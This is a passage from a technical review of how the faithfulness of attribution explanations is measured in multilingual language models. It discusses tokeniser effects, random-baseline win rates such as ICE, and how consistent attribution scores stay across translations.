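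The appendix also gives fertility and comprehensiveness for each dataset, and across these 18 pairs, instead of six, the correlation weakens to −0.29. It is +0.36 within the BERT family and −0.08 within the RoBERTa family, so neither shows the expected pattern. The Spanish sentiment dataset is a clear counterexample, because mBERT makes 0.17 more tokens per word than Spanish BERT, almost as large a gap as any in the table above, yet has higher comprehensiveness (1.64 against 1.13).

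Zhao and Aletras left Hindi out of this analysis because multilingual and single-language models hardly differed there. But Hindi is where the explanation faces its hardest test. Hindi RoBERTa makes 3.67 tokens per word and XLM-R only 1.52, so XLM-R should have much more faithful explanations. In fact, their comprehensiveness is almost the same. Adding the two Hindi pairs to the original six reduces the correlation from −0.91 to −0.14. That number depends heavily on the one extreme pair, but a case that contradicts the explanation is no reason to leave it out. (Chinese is a different matter, since fertility means little without spaces between words.)

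### Swapping the tokeniser

The best evidence for the tokenisation claim comes from an experiment by Zhao and Aletras. They gave XLM-R the tokeniser of French RoBERTa, kept XLM-R's layers, and compared the two models again on the French tasks.

A model can't simply switch tokenisers, because it has no embeddings for tokens it has never seen. Dobler and de Melo (2023), in *FOCUS*, solve this in three steps:

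1. Copy the embeddings of all tokens that the old and new vocabularies share.
2. For each new token, find the shared tokens that are most similar in meaning, using a separate set of simple word vectors trained on text in the target language.
3. Give the new token a weighted average of those tokens' embeddings.

If XLM-R had no token for *fête*, for example, its embedding might become a mixture of those for *soirée* and *festival*. As a formula, with *w* for the weights, which add up to 1:

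*e*(new token) = Σ over the shared tokens *o* of *w*ₒ · *e*(*o*)

Zhao and Aletras also tested an English RoBERTa model that the makers of *WECHSEL* (2021) had adapted to French with a similar method. It uses French RoBERTa's tokeniser as well. These are the comprehensiveness values on the French tasks:

| Method | XLM-R | XLM-R with French tokeniser | English RoBERTa adapted to French | French RoBERTa |
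|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 1.087 | 1.394 | 1.305 | 1.573 |
| Scaled attention | 1.085 | 1.401 | 1.317 | 1.567 |
| Gradient times input | 1.035 | 1.266 | 1.321 | 1.267 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.069 | 1.435 | 1.474 | 1.667 |
| DeepLIFT | 1.001 | 1.353 | 1.309 | 1.476 |

Switching XLM-R to the French tokeniser raises its comprehensiveness for every method, closing about 70 per cent of the gap to French RoBERTa on average. Sufficiency rises by a similar proportion, except for DeepLIFT, where it rises only from 1.013 to 1.032, well below French RoBERTa's 1.201. Soft comprehensiveness stays at about 1.10 throughout, as it does for every French model.

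This is much better evidence than the correlation, because the layers come from the same multilingual model before and after the swap. Multilingual training therefore can't fully explain XLM-R's low values. But the swap also changes things other than where words are split.

The embeddings also change, because many tokens in the new vocabulary start from averages of other tokens' embeddings rather than from embeddings that XLM-R learned. Fine-tuning on the task then has to adjust them, with just 2,000 training examples for French sentiment. Zhao and Aletras report no accuracy for either adapted model, so it isn't clear whether XLM-R with the new vocabulary still classifies as well as the original. A less accurate model could rely on a few obvious words, which would make its rationales easier to find.

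The models may also have had extra training on French. Dobler and de Melo treat this as a separate step after building the embeddings, and in their own experiments it covered 12.8 billion tokens. Zhao and Aletras don't say whether they included it, but they do say that the swapped model shares XLM-R's weights outside the embeddings, which suggests that they didn't, at least before fine-tuning. The adapted English model probably did have further training, because *WECHSEL* compares its models with others "trained for a significantly longer time", which implies that its own had some training in the new language. Results from that model are therefore weak evidence about the effect of the tokeniser alone.

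Model size is probably a smaller concern. Dobler and de Melo note that replacing XLM-R's vocabulary with one of 50,000 tokens cuts the model from 278 to 124 million parameters, the same size as French RoBERTa. The removed parameters are embeddings for unused tokens, which play no part in processing a French sentence.

The most important limitation is that the test removes tokens, and the two tokenisers split words differently. French RoBERTa's tokeniser makes 1.35 tokens per word on these datasets and XLM-R's makes 1.53, so the swap changes both the scores and the pieces that the test removes. Higher comprehensiveness could mean that the scores became more faithful, that removing the top 20 per cent now takes out more complete words, or that random removals do less damage. However, XLM-R splits 33 per cent of French words and French RoBERTa 21 per cent, a difference that seems too small to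 explain such a large rise by itself. The new embeddings may account for some of it.

Repeating the test with whole words would help to separate these explanations. Each model would get one score per word, and the test would remove the same number of words from the same sentences before tokenising. If the swapped XLM-R still did much better than the original, the unit of removal couldn't be the cause. A second control could keep XLM-R's own tokeniser but rebuild some of its embeddings from averages, as FOCUS does, to show how much the new embeddings matter. Both experiments take little compute with models of this size, but they would be harder to run on recent text-generating models, because Llama, Mistral and Gemma are all multilingual and have few single-language counterparts.

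## Checking scores against random choices and a second way of removing text

Removing almost any tokens does some damage to a model's output, yet removal tests treat that damage as evidence that the removed tokens mattered. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, give an extreme example from a related test that removes steps from a model's written reasoning. For Llama-70B on a set of common-sense questions, comprehensiveness was a seemingly excellent 0.95, but the chosen steps beat random ones only 19 per cent of the time. In 53 of 120 settings like this, a threshold on raw comprehensiveness gave a different verdict from a threshold on the comparison with random choices. In 49 of those 53, only the raw measure was favourable.

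Removing tokens can change a classifier's prediction partly because the remaining text looks strange. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) compared ordinary English classifiers with classifiers that had also seen texts with hidden tokens during training. On film-review sentences, accuracy was similar (92.9 and 92.4 per cent), but the comprehensiveness of explanations found by random search was 56 points for the ordinary classifiers and 49 for the others. Part of the 56-point drop therefore probably came from unfamiliar input rather than missing evidence.

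*Double Trouble* (2021) tests two common remedies. One retrains the classifier on texts with parts removed, which produces a different model from the one the user wants to explain. The other uses BERT to fill the gaps with plausible words, which may restore the evidence, for instance by replacing "unpleasant" with "awful". *Back to the Baseline* (2025) describes a similar difficulty with images, where it is hard to separate the influence of the filling model from that of the model under study. In a language with little training text, a good gap-filling model may not exist.

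### How ICE works

ICE leaves the model unchanged and adds two checks, random choices of the same size and a second way of removing text. For each text, the procedure is:

1. Compute importance scores and take the top 20 per cent of tokens as the rationale.
2. Delete all the other tokens and record the probability of the original prediction.
3. Draw 50 random sets with the same number of tokens and do the same with each.
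4. Convert the probabilities to normalised score retention (NSR), defined below.
5. Count how many of the 50 random sets have a lower NSR than the rationale. Their share is the win rate.
6. Repeat the test, but replace the other tokens with tokens from other texts instead of deleting them.

NSR is the normalised sufficiency of the previous section with its terms rearranged, except that p(0) now comes from a prompt with no text in it:

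NSR(*R*) = (p(*R*) − p(0)) / (p(*X*) − p(0))

Higher is again better, but ICE doesn't cut off negative drops, so values can fall below 0 or exceed 1.

The normalisation usually does not change the win rate. The rationale and the random sets share the same p(*X*) and p(0), so the set with the higher p(*R*) also has the higher NSR. This order reverses for texts where p(*X*) is below p(0).

Basu and Chakraborty average the win rates over up to 500 texts and call results below 50 per cent "anti-faithful", 50 to 55 near-random, 55 to 60 weakly faithful and above 60 faithful. Random scores would win about half the time. These limits are conventions, and a win rate doesn't measure how much better a rationale is than the random sets. A rationale that narrowly beats 45 random sets gets the same 90 per cent as one that beats them easily.

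The replacement test, called retrieval infill, excludes tokens that indicate a label, such as obviously positive words. Testing one text both ways takes 102 model runs, plus one for the full text.

### One rationale with two results

In the paper's worked example, a model classifies "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive with a probability of 0.78. With no text, the probability is 0.50. The rationale is *gorgeous* and *seductive*.

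| | Deletion | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining text | gorgeous seductive | gorgeous a seductive an |
| p(*R*) | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| NSR | 0.22/0.28 = 0.79 | 0.11/0.28 = 0.39 |
| Random sets beaten | 46 of 50 | 34 of 50 |
| Win rate | 92% | 68% |

Basu and Chakraborty label the second result "weakly faithful", but 68 per cent still counts as faithful on their own scale, so the 24-point drop in the example does not change the verdict.

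Very short texts are awkward to test this way. Five words form only ten pairs, so a random draw matches a two-word rationale about one time in ten. ICE counts these ties as losses, so even a perfect rationale has an expected win rate of at most 90 per cent. The effect is negligible for a four-token rationale in a 20-token text.

Fifty draws are also few for judging a single text. ICE's p-value is the number of random sets that do at least as well as the rationale, plus one, divided by 51. If the rationale beats 46 of the 50 sets, the p-value is 5/51, or about 0.10, and even beating all 50 gives only 0.02. If the user then corrects for testing 500 texts at once, as ICE does with a 10 per cent false-discovery rate, either at least 99 texts count as significant or none does. Averages over many texts don't have this problem, but judging individual texts calls for several hundred sets.

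### Seven models in six languages

Basu and Chakraborty tested seven text-generating models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on sentiment classification in French, German, Hindi, Chinese, Turkish and Arabic. The models were GPT-2, two versions of Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Mistral, DeepSeek and LFM2, a small model from Liquid AI. The table gives win rates for attention scores in five of these models, first for deletion and then for replacement.

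| Model | French | German | Hindi | Chinese | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 15.8 / 23.9 | 49.1 / 52.2 | 65.4 / 68.8 | 57.5 / 50.0 | 29.7 / 43.2 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 80.8 / 81.8 | 39.1 / 35.1 | 44.6 / 35.1 | 49.1 / 37.3 | 73.0 / 70.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 62.6 / 62.3 | 82.7 / 70.1 | 50.2 / 51.0 | 60.6 / 56.2 | 79.3 / 81.6 |
| Mistral (7B) | 53.5 / 51.0 | 65.6 / 55.5 | 53.1 / 51.3 | 60.2 / 50.0 | 57.2 / 53.1 |
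| DeepSeek (7B) | 67.2 / 54.4 | 43.2 / 12.0 | 65.4 / – | 56.1 / – | 49.0 / 50.7 |

No model does well in every language. Llama 3.1 has the best deletion result in French and the worst in German. Qwen leads in German and Turkish but is close to chance in Hindi.

The averages differ much less. Averaged over all seven models, the deletion win rate is 54 per cent in German, 55 in French, 56 in Hindi and Chinese, and 60 in Turkish. Arabic also averages 60, over the six models with a valid result. The average for short sentences from English film reviews is 57. On this measure, attention scores are only slightly better than random choices in all these languages, including English.

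The method of removal changes many verdicts. In the six languages, 9 of the 39 usable pairs fall on opposite sides of the 55 per cent line, compared with 5 of 28 in English. The largest gap in English is on an inference task, where Llama 3.2 falls from 86.4 per cent under deletion to 42.6 under replacement. Deletion usually gives the higher value on short English texts and replacement usually does on long reviews, perhaps because deleting 80 per cent of a long review leaves little normal text.

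Basu and Chakraborty treat agreement between the two methods as strong evidence and disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. Disagreement is a sound measure of uncertainty, but agreement is weaker evidence than they suggest because both methods use the same model, prompt and data. For example, GPT-2 in French scores badly with both methods, but that result is unreliable. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) gives a more cautious rule, which is to compare attribution methods only under the same kind of text removal.

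Masking is a worse choice than deletion for models like GPT-2. In a test on 100 English sentences, GPT-2's attention win rate was 59.8 per cent with deletion but about 13 per cent with masking, using either of two placeholder symbols. Basu and Chakraborty say that masking makes the outputs of such models degenerate, and they use it only for encoder models like BERT.

### Does splitting predict the win rate?

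To measure splitting, Basu and Chakraborty divide the number of tokens per character in each language by the number in English:

| Tokeniser | French | German | Hindi | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 8.1 | 10.7 |
| Llama 3 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 4.2 |
| Mistral | 1.4 | 1.5 | 5.0 | 5.7 |

GPT-2 splits Hindi text into far more tokens than French text, yet its win rate is 65.4 per cent in Hindi and 15.8 per cent in French. The paper concludes that tokenisation alone doesn't explain the differences.

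Their figures support this. The table covers four of the models (both Llamas share a tokeniser) in four languages, giving 16 ratios, each paired with a deletion win rate. The correlation is +0.26, so if anything, win rates are slightly higher where there is more splitting. Without GPT-2 in French, the correlation is +0.21. The ratios are imperfect because a Chinese character carries much more meaning than a Latin letter, but a better measure seems unlikely to show a strong negative relationship. Basu and Chakraborty nevertheless describe a mechanism by which splitting dilutes the scores and makes them less faithful, but they don't test it in any of their experiments.

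This doesn't necessarily conflict with the correlation of −0.91 between fertility and comprehensiveness gaps that Zhao and Aletras report, because the two studies measure different things. Zhao and Aletras compared two models that they had fine-tuned on the same data in the same language, and measured how far a rationale's result exceeded a random one's. ICE compares languages with different datasets, mostly in models that were only prompted, and measures how often a rationale beats a random one. Splitting could make one French model's scores worse than another's without making Hindi scores worse than French ones.

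Comparing models within each language in ICE makes the two questions more similar. In French, GPT-2 splits text the most and has by far the lowest win rate. In Hindi it also splits text the most, but its win rate is higher than those of Mistral and both Llamas. German and Chinese show no clear pattern. Zhao and Aletras's French tokeniser swap is better evidence that the tokeniser can matter than their correlation is, and ICE's results don't contradict it.

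### The French results for GPT-2

The French value of 15.8 per cent is the most striking in the study, and it needs checking. Its 95 per cent interval runs from 11.2 to 20.4, so it isn't an accident of a few odd reviews. (The interval is wider than 500 independent reviews could produce, so this run may have used fewer.) But the paper contains other values for GPT-2's attention scores that ought to be similar:

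| Test | French | German |
|---|---|---|
| Main results, deletion | 15.8 | 49.1 |
| Main results, replacement | 23.9 | 52.2 |
| Test of rationale length, at 20% | 49.0 | 52.7 |
| Translated English sentences | 37.6 | 34.1 |

Each language has its own dataset, so a difference between the French and German win rates could come from comparing film reviews with customer feedback. As a control, Basu and Chakraborty machine-translated 200 English film-review sentences into both languages. On these sentences, the French win rate rose to 37.6 per cent and the German one fell, which removed the German lead. The 3.5-point gap between the translated results could be due to chance. Basu and Chakraborty rightly conclude that their results can't be used to rank languages.

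They don't compare the control with the English version of this dataset, on which GPT-2's win rate is 60.6 per cent. Its win rate is 23 points lower on the French translation and 27 points lower on the German one. The English figure comes from a larger sample, and translation may blur the sentiment, but this is the study's closest match in content between English and another language. It suggests that GPT-2's attention scores really are worse in French and German. The comparison doesn't show whether the cause is splitting or GPT-2's weak knowledge of the two languages.

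The value of 49.0 is harder to explain. It comes from a test of how rationale length affects the win rate, and at a length of 20 per cent the setting looks the same as in the main results. The method of removal can't explain the gap, because replacement gives 23.9. A mix-up with gradient scores can't explain it either, because they also give 15 to 16 per cent in the main results. The other three attention results in the same test, for GPT-2 in German and LFM2 in both languages, are within 5 points of the main results, so the problem seems specific to GPT-2 in French.

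A different prompt is one possible cause. In English, changing the wording of the prompt moved GPT-2's attention win rate on the same dataset between 43 and 73 per cent. Another possible cause is the reversal in the NSR formula. Suppose GPT-2 leans towards "positive" even without a text, with p(0) = 0.70, and a French review lowers this to p(*X*) = 0.60. The prediction is still "positive". If the rationale leaves a probability of 0.68 and a random set leaves 0.62, their NSR values are:

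rationale: (0.68 − 0.70)/(0.60 − 0.70) = 0.2

random set: (0.62 − 0.70)/(0.60 − 0.70) = 0.8

The rationale loses even though it preserves the prediction better. This order is defensible for unsigned scores, because the review as a whole lowered the probability, but it penalises a method for finding words that support the prediction. If the share of such reviews differed between the two runs, the win rates could differ widely. This is only a guess, since the paper doesn't report how often p(*X*) was below p(0).

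In the length test, GPT-2's French win rate stays between 47.6 and 49.0 per cent at every rationale length from 10 to 50 per cent, whereas its German win rate rises from 47.2 to 66.6 per cent. One would expect a flat rate near 50 per cent if the scores had nothing to do with the output. Because the French rates are all below 50 per cent, they don't support trusting GPT-2's attention scores in French. But they also don't establish that the scores are far worse than random, which is what the main table implies.

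The German climb is a warning because, on the study's scale, the same scores are anti-faithful at 10 per cent and faithful at 50. For LFM2 in French, the 20 per cent used in the main results gives the lowest value of the five lengths, 64.0, compared with 76.6 at 10 per cent and 79.1 at 50.

### Could the models do the task?

ICE reports no accuracy for any model in the six languages, and it reports GPT-2's accuracy only in English. With the standard prompt, GPT-2 classified 52 per cent of the short film-review sentences correctly, about as well as a coin toss. On the inference task it got 31 per cent, while guessing among three labels would give about 33. GPT-2's attention win rates in the same test were 72.7 and 63.7 per cent.

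Scores can be faithful even when the model's predictions are wrong, but a high win rate then shows only that some tokens affect the output more than others. OpenAI trained GPT-2 almost entirely on English text, so it probably cannot tell a positive Hindi review from a negative one. The paper's practical guidelines still list GPT-2 for Hindi with the comment that it "works surprisingly well", which is bad advice for anyone who also needs correct labels.

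The study also cuts every text off after 512 tokens. If GPT-2 averages four characters per token in English, it averages about half a character per token in Hindi, so the limit falls after about 2,000 characters in an English review and about 250 in a Hindi one. A model that splits words heavily may therefore never process the end of a long review, where writers often give their verdict.

### Word fragments in the random sets

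Splitting words into tokens affects the random sets as well as the rationale. Suppose a sentence has ten words of three tokens each, and the six-token rationale is two complete words. A random set of six tokens contains at least one complete word in only about 5 per cent of draws, so the model usually receives six fragments. The rationale may then score better than the random sets because it is readable, even if it contains the wrong two words. When every word is a single token, random sets always consist of complete words, and the rationale does not have this advantage.

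A method that tends to give neighbouring pieces similar scores would benefit most from this in languages whose words are split into many pieces. This might help explain GPT-2's 65 per cent in Hindi, though the paper doesn't show which tokens the rationales contained.

Replacing tokens with ones from other texts preserves the length of the input, but the result can be as unnatural as a text with gaps. In heavily split text, the replacements are mostly pieces of words, and in GPT-2's Hindi many are parts of characters. The filter for label-indicating tokens also has less information to use, because a piece such as *grada* from *desagradable* ("unpleasant") carries no clear sentiment by itself.

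As in other removal tests, working with whole words avoids most of these difficulties:

1. Score the words and keep the top 20 per cent.
2. Draw random sets with the same number of words and a similar total number of tokens.
3. Delete the other words, or replace them with words from other texts in the same language, and only then run the tokeniser.
4. Compare the probabilities of the predicted class directly, which avoids the reversal in the formula, and count ties as half a win.
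5. Report the accuracy, the probability with no text, and the win rates for both kinds of removal and several rationale lengths.

Even whole-word replacement needs care in languages with many endings, such as Turkish and Finnish, because a random word will rarely have the right case for its new position. A list of excluded sentiment words also has to cover their inflected forms, so excluding words by dictionary form is safer than excluding them by spelling.

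### Other removal tests in non-English text

*Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (2026) removed the highest-scoring tokens from English posts and from posts that mix Hindi with English, then measured how far a classifier's confidence fell. Integrated Gradients caused the largest falls, 0.72 and 0.74 in two English tests and 0.82 in the mixed posts, while LIME's falls were small. The paper takes the large falls as a sign of a strong causal link and concludes that the faithfulness of gradient-based methods carries over better between languages.

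The ranking of methods within each dataset is useful because all the methods were tested on the same classifier with the same kind of removal. The comparison between languages is weaker because the measure is a raw fall in confidence. Removing random tokens might also lower confidence more in the mixed posts, for instance if the tokeniser splits Hindi words in Latin letters into many pieces. Win rates for the two datasets would show whether the 0.82 reflects better scores or a classifier that is more easily disturbed.

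*Lost in Interpretation* (2026) also uses removal tests in Hindi, Arabic and other languages, but it tests evidence that the models themselves identify rather than computed scores. For models that write text, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* includes random scores as one more method in its deletion tests of Llama and Mistral. This control takes less compute than 50 draws per text and would work equally well in other languages, but the paper's datasets are all English.

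## Comparing the scores of a sentence with those of its translation

Removal tests run the model on text with gaps or stray words. Zaman and Belinkov avoid this in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* by giving a multilingual model a sentence and its translation and checking whether matching words get similar scores. They call the result cross-lingual faithfulness, but cross-lingual consistency is a safer name because the test compares the two sets of scores only with each other, not with what the model relied on.

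### Aligning the words and correlating the scores

The test has five steps:

1. Score every word of an English text and of its translation, using the same model and attribution method.
2. Find out which words correspond, using a word-alignment program.
3. For each English word, add up the scores of the foreign words aligned with it.
4. Compute the Spearman rank correlation between the English scores and these sums.
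5. Average the correlations over all texts and languages.

Suppose the English sentence is *The shop closes at 8pm* and the German one is *Der Laden schließt um 20 Uhr*. The German for *8pm* is two words, *20* and *Uhr*, so we have to add their scores. The pairing of *8pm* with *20 Uhr* comes from the paper, but the rest of the example, including the scores, is invented.

| English word | Score | Rank | German | Sum of scores | Rank |
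|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.02 | 5 | Der | 0.03 | 4 |
| shop | 0.10 | 3 | Laden | 0.15 | 3 |
| closes | 0.30 | 1 | schließt | 0.22 | 2 |
| at | 0.05 | 4 | um | 0.01 | 5 |
| 8pm | 0.25 | 2 | 20, Uhr | 0.18 + 0.09 = 0.27 | 1 |

With *d* for the difference between a word's two ranks and *n* for the number of words, the rank correlation is:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Four words differ by one rank, so Σ*d*² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120 = 0.80. A value of 1 means the same order in both languages, and 0 means no relationship. For *L* languages and *M* texts, the final figure is:

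consistency = (1/*L*)(1/*M*) Σ over the languages Σ over the texts of ρ

The premise is one of three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) found behind existing tests of faithfulness in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. It holds that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. A method is therefore unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs and outputs. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that this is more useful for disproving faithfulness than for proving it, since a proof would mean checking a very large number of inputs. They also note that such tests are hard to apply to text because nobody can change a word by a tiny amount, a problem that translation gets around.

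### Averages and norms over the embedding

Zaman and Belinkov trained mBERT and XLM-R, three times each, to predict whether one English sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They then tested the models on XNLI, a set of such sentence pairs in 15 languages. The main results use Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French, which both models handle well. Both models are small, old classifiers, so the figures may not hold for current models that generate text.

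Gradient methods return one number for each of the 768 dimensions of an embedding. To get a single score, the user has to combine them, and the choice turns out to matter more than the choice of method:

| Method | Average over dimensions | Euclidean norm |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.06 | 0.72 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.19 | 0.61 |
| Absolute gradient | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Suppose an embedding has only two dimensions, and gradient times input gives 0.5 and −0.4 for an English word and 0.4 and −0.5 for its translation. The averages are 0.05 and −0.05, so the word seems to support the prediction in one language and oppose it in the other. Both norms are √0.41 ≈ 0.64. Positive and negative numbers mostly cancel in an average, so a small shift can change its sign. Nothing cancels in a norm. Absolute gradients don't cancel either, which is why averaging them gives the same result as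 taking their norm.

Greater stability across languages does not make norms better explanations. Averaging gives the ordinary gradient-times-input score divided by 768, so it ranks words in the same order as that score and keeps the sign, which the norm drops. In a classifier with two classes, the gradients for the two probabilities are exact opposites, so each word's norm is the same for both classes. Scores that don't distinguish the reasons for "positive" from the reasons for "negative" will naturally be more stable across languages.

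The methods that hide words also return signed scores, and they did badly too, with correlations of 0.23 for Shapley values, 0.15 for occlusion and 0.04 for LIME. Sampling noise is probably part of the reason for Shapley values and LIME. Zaman and Belinkov fitted LIME's word weights to only 50 altered texts. If the scores from two runs on the same English text correlated at only 0.3, for example, the scores of a text and its translation would be unlikely to correlate more strongly. Zaman and Belinkov don't report how well repeated runs agree, so their conclusion that gradient methods are usually more faithful than these methods is premature.

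### A score that ignores the prediction

A method could give consistent scores across translations without using the model's decision. For example, scoring words by their number of letters would probably give a positive correlation between English and German, because long words often have long translations.

Zaman and Belinkov include something close to this control, although they treat it as another attribution method. This method, Activation, scores each word by its embedding alone, so the score doesn't depend on what the model predicts. Using the norm (length) of the embedding gives a consistency of 0.70, compared with 0.72 for the best real method and 0.61 for Integrated Gradients. Even the average of the embedding's coordinates, which has no obvious meaning, reaches 0.75 for mBERT in Spanish, higher than any real method in that setting.

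This also casts doubt on gradient times input, the method with the highest score. It multiplies the gradient by the embedding, so its norm tends to be large when the embedding is long. The norm of the gradient alone scores 0.57. The norm of the embedding alone scores 0.70, even though it doesn't depend on the prediction. Gradient times input scores 0.72, only 0.02 more than the embedding alone.

Embedding lengths may agree across languages because they depend on how rare a word is. *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) divided BERT's vocabulary into four frequency bands and found that the average length rises from 0.95 for the most common words to 1.45 for the rarest. In mBERT the relationship seems to be reversed, at least for the representations it computes in context. *An Isotropy Analysis in the Multilingual BERT Embedding Space* (2021) analyzed English,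 Spanish and Arabic and found rare words near the origin and frequent ones far from it. Either direction is consistent with this explanation, as long as it is the same in both languages. The explanation also requires a word and its translation to be about equally common, which *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT* (2019) suggests but doesn't measure. A simpler cause is that names, numbers and punctuation marks are often the same tokens in both texts, and the same token has the same embedding.

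Zaman and Belinkov find that consistency varies much more between methods (a standard deviation of 0.25) than comprehensiveness or sufficiency does (0.01 and 0.02), and take this as a sign that it distinguishes them better. But much of the spread is the gap between signed and unsigned scores, so it doesn't make up for the test's problems. Removal tests aren't clearly better here. Embedding length correctly ranks worst of all the methods on sufficiency, but the average of the coordinates ranks second best.

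*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) offers a way to put the problem precisely. It defines the diagnosticity of a metric as the probability that the metric prefers the more faithful of two explanations *u* and *v*:

D = P(the metric prefers *u* | *u* is more faithful than *v*)

That study used random scores as the unfaithful explanations. Cross-lingual consistency would do well on such a test, since random scores have an average correlation of about zero. It would do badly if embedding length were the unfaithful explanation, because it rates embedding length much higher than occlusion and Shapley values, which at least depend on the prediction.

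A harder test needs pairs of models that give the same answer for different, known reasons. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) built such pairs to test metrics for explanations that models write in words. They edited one copy of a model to treat the singer Rihanna as a researcher and another to treat her as a lawyer. Both copies should then deny that she is a singer, and a good metric should rate each copy's own reason above the other's. All seven metrics they tried often failed to beat a random baseline. That result can't be assumed to hold for token scores, but the same design would work for them. One could train a multilingual classifier so that a planted word decides the label, then check whether consistency is higher for the methods that find that word.

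### Why Thai scores lowest

Average consistency across all the methods is much lower in the three languages that the models handle worst. The table also shows results for two individual methods, both with norms and averaged over the two models.

| Language | Task accuracy | Consistency, all methods | Gradient times input | Embedding length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
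| French | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| German | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Bulgarian | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Swahili | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Urdu | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Thai | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.21 |

Zaman and Belinkov report a correlation of 0.83 between accuracy and consistency over these seven languages. This doesn't show that explanations get less faithful where the model is weaker, because consistency can fall without any loss of faithfulness. Embedding length, in the last column, never reflected the prediction, yet its consistency falls from about 0.70 to 0.21 in Thai and correlates with accuracy at 0.72 across the seven languages.

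Much of the drop must therefore come from something other than the explanations. The pattern within the two groups of languages fits this. Among the four European languages, higher accuracy goes with higher consistency, but among the other three the order is reversed. Thai has the best accuracy of the three and by far the lowest consistency. Thai is written without spaces between words, so errors in finding and aligning the words are an obvious possible cause.

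Different predictions may explain another part. The premise requires similar outputs as well as similar inputs, but the formula averages over all texts, and the paper doesn't mention excluding those where the predictions differ. mBERT was right on 81 per cent of the English items and 51 per cent of the Swahili ones, so its answers must have differed between the two languages on at least 30 per cent of the items. For such an item, the test may compare the reasons for predicting "contradiction" in English with the reasons for predicting "neutral" in Swahili.

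Zaman and Belinkov also computed scores for the training loss. This loss depends on the probability of the correct label, so the scores concern the same class in both languages. In the four European languages, this raised the consistency of Shapley values from 0.23 to 0.27 and of occlusion from 0.15 to 0.20. The consistency of the norm of gradient times input stayed at 0.72, as expected for a score that hardly depends on which class it explains.

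### Words that don't match one to one

A single alignment error can change the correlation a lot when the sentence is short. If the program had found no match for *8pm* in the example above, the sum for that word would be 0 and the correlation would fall from 0.80 to 0.30, although neither the model nor the attribution method has changed. When Zaman and Belinkov replaced their alignments with random ones, the correlations dropped to nearly zero. This confirms that the alignments carry information, but not that they are good enough in every language.

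Even a perfect alignment can give the wrong answer when one word corresponds to several. The Swahili for *I will always love you* is *Nitakupenda daima*, where *daima* means "always" and the first word means all the rest. The formula gives every English word the full score of the Swahili word aligned with it. Here are some invented scores:

| English word | English score | Swahili | Score passed to the English word |
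|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.05 | Nitakupenda | 0.50 |
| will | 0.02 | Nitakupenda | 0.50 |
| always | 0.10 | daima | 0.10 |
| love | 0.40 | Nitakupenda | 0.50 |
| you | 0.08 | Nitakupenda | 0.50 |

Matching phrases have nearly the same scores in both languages. "I will love you" totals 0.55 in English and 0.50 in Swahili, and "always" scores 0.10 in both. But the rank correlation is −0.35, because *I*, *will* and *you* are each given the high score of a Swahili word to which they contribute little.

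The user can fix this by adding up scores in both languages. All words that the alignment links, directly or through other words, form one group, and the user compares each group's total in one language with its total in the other. In the example, this leaves two groups, which are in the same order in both languages. The scores become coarser, as they do with mismatched boundaries in Chinese. Turkish, Finnish and Swahili would lose the most detail.

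Splitting words into tokens can also lower the correlation. Summing token norms tends to give higher scores to words with many tokens, and a word split into five tokens may have a one-token English translation. Scoring whole words directly avoids this problem.

### When the model treats the translations differently

In the earlier French example, a classifier had learned from complaints about a noisy venue and treated the word *fête* as negative. Suppose the classifier is multilingual and has seen no such complaints in English. Given the English sentence "Nobody wants to go to this party", it may rely on "nobody" and still predict "negative". A faithful method should then rank *fête* first in French and "nobody" first in English. The method would score worse on the consistency test because of this difference.

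Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, make this objection to consistency tests in general and support it with an experiment on English. They built a sentiment classifier in two parts. The first picks about 20 per cent of the words, and the second sees only those, so we know which words the prediction uses. They then searched for synonym replacements that kept the prediction the same but made the first part pick different words. With up to 10 per cent of the words replaced, 32 per cent of the sentences had a version that shared none of the picked words with the original, even counting synonyms as identical. With 20 per cent replaced, 51 per cent of the sentences did.

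A program searched for these worst cases, whereas a translator isn't trying to mislead the model, so the figures overstate how often this happens with translations. They still show that the same prediction on two nearly identical sentences is weak evidence of the same reasoning. Ju and colleagues point out that with two classes, even completely random reasoning would give the same answer half the time.

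Zaman and Belinkov tested whether their models treat translations as similar inputs. They checked whether the final internal representations of eight texts were more similar to those of their translations than to those of ten randomly chosen sets of texts. The multilingual models passed more often than the single-language ones. But this is a weak test, because a text and its translation can be the closest match available and still lead to different answers.

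In *Can you map it to English?*, Ravisankar, Han and colleagues (2026) measured alignment for individual texts. They took questions that Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) answers correctly in English, and compared those it also gets right in another language with those it gets wrong in that language. They counted a story with two possible endings as aligned if the representation of each version in the other language was closer to that of the English version with the same ending than to that of the other English version. Alignment was higher for the questions answered correctly in both languages in 30 of 33 comparisons, though only 8 of the differences were statistically significant.

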